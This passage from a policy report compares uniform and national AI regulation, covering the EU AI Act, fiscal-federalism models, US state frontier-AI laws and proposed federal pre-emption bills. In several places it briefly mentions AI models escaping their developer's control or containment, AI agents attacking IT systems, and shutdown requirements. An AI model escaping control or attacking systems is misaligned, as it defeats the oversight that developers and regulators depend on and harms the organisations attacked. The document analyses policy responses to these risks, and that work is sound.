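The Commission's view of the exemption looks slightly stronger for developers that already sell frontier models in Europe, because Article 55 expressly mentions development. The lawyers' objection is much harder to answer for a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use. Only the Court of Justice or a change in the law can settle the question.

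### What better national implementation would fix

Even if all 27 states had named well-funded authorities by August 2025 and applied the AI Act identically, that would have solved only some of these problems.

| Problem | Main cause | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in Denmark to handle a complaint about an unlabelled deepfake | Late national law | No |
| No contact point to send a request to the AI Office | Late national designation | No |
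| Postponed duties for high-risk systems | Late standards and late national arrangements | Probably, perhaps for less time |
| Too few people to examine frontier models | EU budget and hiring | Yes |
| The EU learns of an incident from a blog post | Weak reporting and no central powers before August | Yes |
| Doubt about tests inside a company | Wording of the Act | Yes |

The problems that would remain matter most for the models themselves. National authorities had no power to inspect OpenAI's models under the Act, so Denmark's unfinished supervisory system made no difference to the July incident. Gaps in national supervision matter more for products that other companies build on those models, and they will matter even more when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

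National differences could still affect what the AI Office learns about an incident. In October it was asking the developers whether their models had hit any organisations in the EU, although the open letter from the three civil society groups treats attacks on European IT systems as established fact. The Commission may only have been checking information it already had. A European company attacked this way would probably report it to its national cybersecurity agency or data-protection authority, and might not realise that an AI agent was responsible. If the national agency didn't pass the report on, the AI Office would have to rely on the developer's account. At very little cost, national breach forms could ask whether an AI agent may have been involved, and agencies could forward any such reports to the AI Office.

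## Uniform rules or room for national experiments

Governments can remove the differences between their national rules, or keep some to learn which rules work. Economists studied this choice long before frontier AI existed, and their work helps show what the better option depends on.

### When one rule works better than several

*Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises the economist Wallace Oates's 1972 comparison of central and local government. A central government provides the same level of a public service everywhere, although residents of different places may want different levels. Local governments can provide the level their residents want, but have little reason to consider effects on their neighbours. Oates's decentralisation theorem states that local control is better when there are no such spillovers.

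A small invented example shows how spillovers change the answer. States A and B each decide how many units of safety testing to require, and requiring g units costs a state g²/2. Each unit that their own state requires is worth 4 to the people of A and 6 to the people of B. Each unit that the other state requires is worth a fraction k of that.

Acting alone, A requires 4 units and B requires 6, because each counts only its own benefit. The best levels for the two states together are 4 + 6k in A and 6 + 4k in B. The best uniform level is their average, 5 + 5k.

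| Spillover (k) | Value lost with separate rules | Value lost with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 26 | 0 |

A single uniform rule works better than separate national rules once k exceeds about 0.16. For a model's dangerous abilities, k is probably close to 1, because a developer that fixes a model after a test in one country usually fixes it for everyone. For a check on how a chatbot answers medical questions in Estonian, k is close to 0. The theorem therefore supports uniform rules for dangerous abilities and leaves room for national rules on local uses.

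The example assumes both states know what a unit of testing is worth. If the test doesn't work, a uniform rule imposes it on everyone. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) also rejects a simple choice between centralisation and decentralisation.

### The case for uniform rules

The case for uniform rules rests on three premises: harms cross borders, one lenient state puts all the others at risk, and fixed compliance costs multiply when rules differ between countries. The first premise is hard to dispute for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is weaker for harms that depend on how a local employer or hospital uses a model.

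The risk that one lenient state poses to the others depends on what its approval allows. Suppose 27 authorities each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one approval opens every market, a developer willing to try all 27 has a 94% chance of finding an authority that misses the flaw. If instead any authority that finds the flaw can get the developer to fix the model for everyone, the flaw remains only if all 27 miss it, which would almost never happen. Real authorities use many of the same tests, so their mistakes overlap, which makes the first probability too high and the second too low.

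In the EU, a carmaker or crypto firm approved in one member state can sell in all of them. Frontier AI developers have no such passport there, and California cannot approve a model on New York's behalf. Even without a passport, a lenient country can expose others to harm if a developer keeps a dangerous model there for internal use and the model escapes, or if criminals there use the model to attack people abroad. Uniform rules within the EU or the United States would not prevent this if the lenient country were outside both.

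The burden of repeated fixed costs is clearest for small companies. If complying with one state's law costs €200,000, complying separately with 27 such laws costs €5.4 million. That could ruin a firm with €10 million in revenue but would hardly matter to a frontier developer. The total rises much more slowly if one document can satisfy several laws.

### The case for variety

Supporters of national experiments argue that nobody yet knows which evaluations work. Bengio and colleagues report that it is too early to judge in detail how the new laws affect companies' practices or the actual risks. They add that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

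A uniform rule could also repeat the same mistake everywhere. Most frontier laws define the models they cover mainly by training compute. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes some alternatives to compute thresholds. An early version of New York's law covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones, but legislators replaced this with California's threshold. If small models do prove dangerous, both states' laws will miss them. The EU can at least cover a model below its threshold by designating it.

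The remaining premise is that a captured or understaffed supervisor leaves no second check. The AI Office's small team makes this a practical concern, but another authority helps only if it is competent. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that American states are competent, and argues that Illinois cannot properly run a technical audit programme for companies based in other states. Illinois law lets developers pay their own auditors and gives the state no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome.

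The case for uniformity is mostly about which duties companies have, while the case for variety is mostly about how to test models. For example, countries could all require companies to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but allow different ways of testing it.

### Would states run the experiments?

In 1932 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis said that states in a federation can serve as "laboratories" for new policies. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) notes that people have since used his remark in the Supreme Court to defend state choices on subjects from medical marijuana to jury trials. Oates also counted experimentation among the main benefits of decentralisation.

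One objection to relying on national experiments is that each government will wait for another to run them. Suppose a new way of testing models costs €20 million to develop and is worth €2 million to each of the 27 EU states. Together they would gain €54 million, but no state would pay €20 million for its own €2 million benefit. A central government would pay, because it counts the benefit to everyone.

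Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that free-riding grows with the number of governments, which favours central experiments. Having more policies to choose from can favour local experiments instead, because in Strumpf's model a central government can try only one policy at a time, while local policymakers can try several at once and learn more by trying something new than by copying a neighbour.

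The EU has many governments, and there are many possible ways to test AI, so the model leads to no clear conclusion. Its assumption about central government also fits legislation better than testing, since the AI Office could hire three teams and have each use a different method on the same AI model.

Free-riding probably discourages states less from writing laws than from building expertise. California passed a frontier law even though other states could copy it for free. Drafting a law costs little compared with hiring people who can evaluate a model, and few states have tried to hire them.

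### What an informative experiment needs

Governments learn little from experimenting with rules unless the measures are comparable, the rules vary, the results are public and someone has set a date to review them. Illinois comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its law of July 2026 differs from California's and New York's on an important question by requiring outside audits of developers' safety practices, which the other two states leave optional.

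A comparison of Illinois and California has no proper control group, because a developer sells the same model in both states and an audit for Illinois also protects Californians. If no accident happens in either state, nobody can tell whether an audit prevented one. Illinois could still learn what problems the audit found that the developer had missed, how much it cost and whether the developer changed anything. Other states could use those results if auditors recorded them in a common format and Illinois published them.

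The number of frontier models is also small. Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a state introduces a test that always detects it. If the state tests ten models before its review date, the chance that it finds at least one dangerous model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reviewers who counted only discoveries would probably conclude that the test was useless, even though it detects the ability every time. A better way to evaluate tests would be to plant known flaws in some models and see which tests find them.

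Most national differences in the EU fail these conditions. States have chosen different kinds of supervisors but have not agreed on how to measure success or when to compare results. A country that missed the deadline for naming an authority did not do so to test light enforcement. National sandboxes are deliberate experiments, but they will reveal little about the models themselves.

A central supervisor could run a better experiment than 27 member states acting separately. It could assign evaluation teams to models at random, have two teams test the same version, and publish what each found. Developers could not pick their testers, just as American banks could not pick their examiners during the rotation.

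### The American fight over state laws

The United States is a practical example of this argument. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed none. Federal politicians had by then spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states whose laws were "onerous".

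The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. This probably overstates the order's effect in Colorado, where the governor had already asked legislators to rework the state's AI law and they had postponed it. The order did not stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). The framework would override state laws that the administration considers cumbersome. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required outside audits and given the federal testing centre $100 million a year. In exchange, it would have barred states from enforcing laws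 "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but that its pre-emption of state laws made it harmful overall. It would have blocked state laws from 2027 through 2029, when models may be much more dangerous. Its wording also reached beyond frontier safety. A document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks among those the draft would displace. The draft would have replaced the watermark duty with voluntary standards.

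The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would create a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but welcomed the bill's narrower pre-emption.

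In September, senators from both parties were discussing another bill, according to a Reuters story cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, would let the government block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published its text.

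None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, when unfinished bills lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state laws to keep differing but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

### A patchwork or three similar laws?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 AI bills. Most bills never become law. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33, from 12 states, contained rules specifically for AI developers or deployers. Many of the rest funded research, governed the state's own use of AI or dealt with deepfakes.

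The count is enough to reject the claim about fifty directions, but the 33 laws could still conflict with one another. One confusing law in California could also burden developers more than a dozen clear ones elsewhere. For frontier models, the texts of the laws are better evidence than the count. Bullock calls the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, and notes that the June federal draft copied some of California's almost word for word. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with each state adding something to a shared base.

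CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, developers were expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. The frameworks differed more in which models and harms they covered.

This similarity weakens both the case for pre-emption and the case for state experiments. Developers pay little extra to comply with three nearly identical laws, so there is less need to pre-empt them. But legislators learn little more from three near-copies than from one. New York and Illinois adopted much of California's text before anyone could know whether it had reduced any risk.

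CSIS calls the states laboratories because strict bills failed and modest ones passed, but this mostly tested what a legislature would accept. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left that requirement out, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. CSIS also attributes much of the similarity between the bills to the same experts, companies and campaign groups helping to draft several of them. That helps good ideas spread, but it could also spread mistakes.

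### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

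Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend it. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the models. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft bill does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic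 risk. Because it would override state laws and would not let any federal agency strengthen the rules, only Congress could correct a mistake.

A developer has reason to want a court involved. In June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. But a court can protect a company after the government acts, as under the Senate proposal, where the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision. Letting the government act first is safer when the danger is imminent, because the model stays off the market while the court decides.

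Anthropic said the draft's pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

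As Hashim acknowledges, the draft also had some stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act, including on companies' security and on models that escape containment. Its main weakness is that it combined broad pre-emption of state law with a federal supervisor that could do very little. If states may not add protections, the central authority needs enough power to provide them.

### Designs between the extremes

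Lawmakers can combine common rules with some national freedom in several ways.

| Design | Choice of a lenient authority | Inconsistent evaluations | Weaker oversight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Reduces the gain from it | Does not prevent them | Reduces it if states enforce the floor | Repeated tests |
| Common ceiling | Little effect by itself | Reduces them | Can make it worse | Gaps stay open until central lawmakers act |
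| Floor with notified, time-limited additions | Reduces the gain from it | Limits them | Can reduce it | Reviews and some extra tests |
| Peer review | Exposes lenient authorities | Reduces them gradually | Reduces it where an authority exists | Staff time, with no power to compel |
| Central supervisor using national staff | Removes most of the choice | Removes most of them | Depends on that supervisor | No independent second decision |

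A common floor requires every state to enforce a minimum and lets any state go further. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill takes this approach for some subjects, letting states protect children and consumers more strongly than federal law does. A floor for frontier models would let one concerned state add a test for everyone's benefit. But if ten states each added a different test, the developer's safety staff would have to handle all ten.

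A common ceiling stops states from demanding more, but it doesn't by itself make them do anything. Bullock notes that the 2025 moratorium would have removed many state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. The FRONTIER Act would combine its ceiling with federal duties, which is much better, but the ceiling would still prevent a state from testing for a danger that Congress had overlooked.

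A state could try such a test as a time-limited addition to the common rules. It would first notify the central supervisor, explain what existing tests miss and choose a measure of success. After perhaps three years, it would publish the results, and the addition would end unless the state justified renewing it or every state adopted it. EU law would have to change to allow this for frontier models, because the treaty's current exceptions barely let a state add such a test.

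The Great American AI Act draft instead put the time limit on the ceiling on state rules, so states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing for three years. A state's time-limited addition would end unless it was renewed. An expiring ceiling puts pressure on Congress to keep its law current, but this one would have blocked state experiments during three years of rapid progress in AI. Time-limited additions would allow those experiments from the start, although small states would probably still leave most of them to others.

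In peer review, authorities examine one another's work, as ESMA did with Malta's crypto licensing. Reviewers could give several national authorities the same test case, such as a biased recruitment tool, and compare their decisions. This costs little and could show whether identical rules lead to different results. However, a weak authority can ignore the reviewers' advice, and a country with no authority has nothing to review. In the EU, peer review suits AI systems better than frontier models because national authorities supervise AI systems.

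A central supervisor can also borrow staff from national authorities. The European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks this way since 2014, with teams that combine its own officials and national ones. If each of the 27 EU states lent the AI Office two specialists, the 54 people would be enough to more than double the model-evaluation unit it had in July 2026. Many states would struggle to spare two, and their own supervision of AI products would suffer. But the specialists would take what they learned back to their national authorities.

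Borrowed staff work for the same supervisor and may adopt its assumptions, so they do not automatically provide a second opinion. The AI Office could have a separate national team test some models with methods the team chooses, and require officials to answer in writing if the two teams disagreed. The developer would still deal with one authority, and a danger in those models would go undetected only if both teams' tests missed it.
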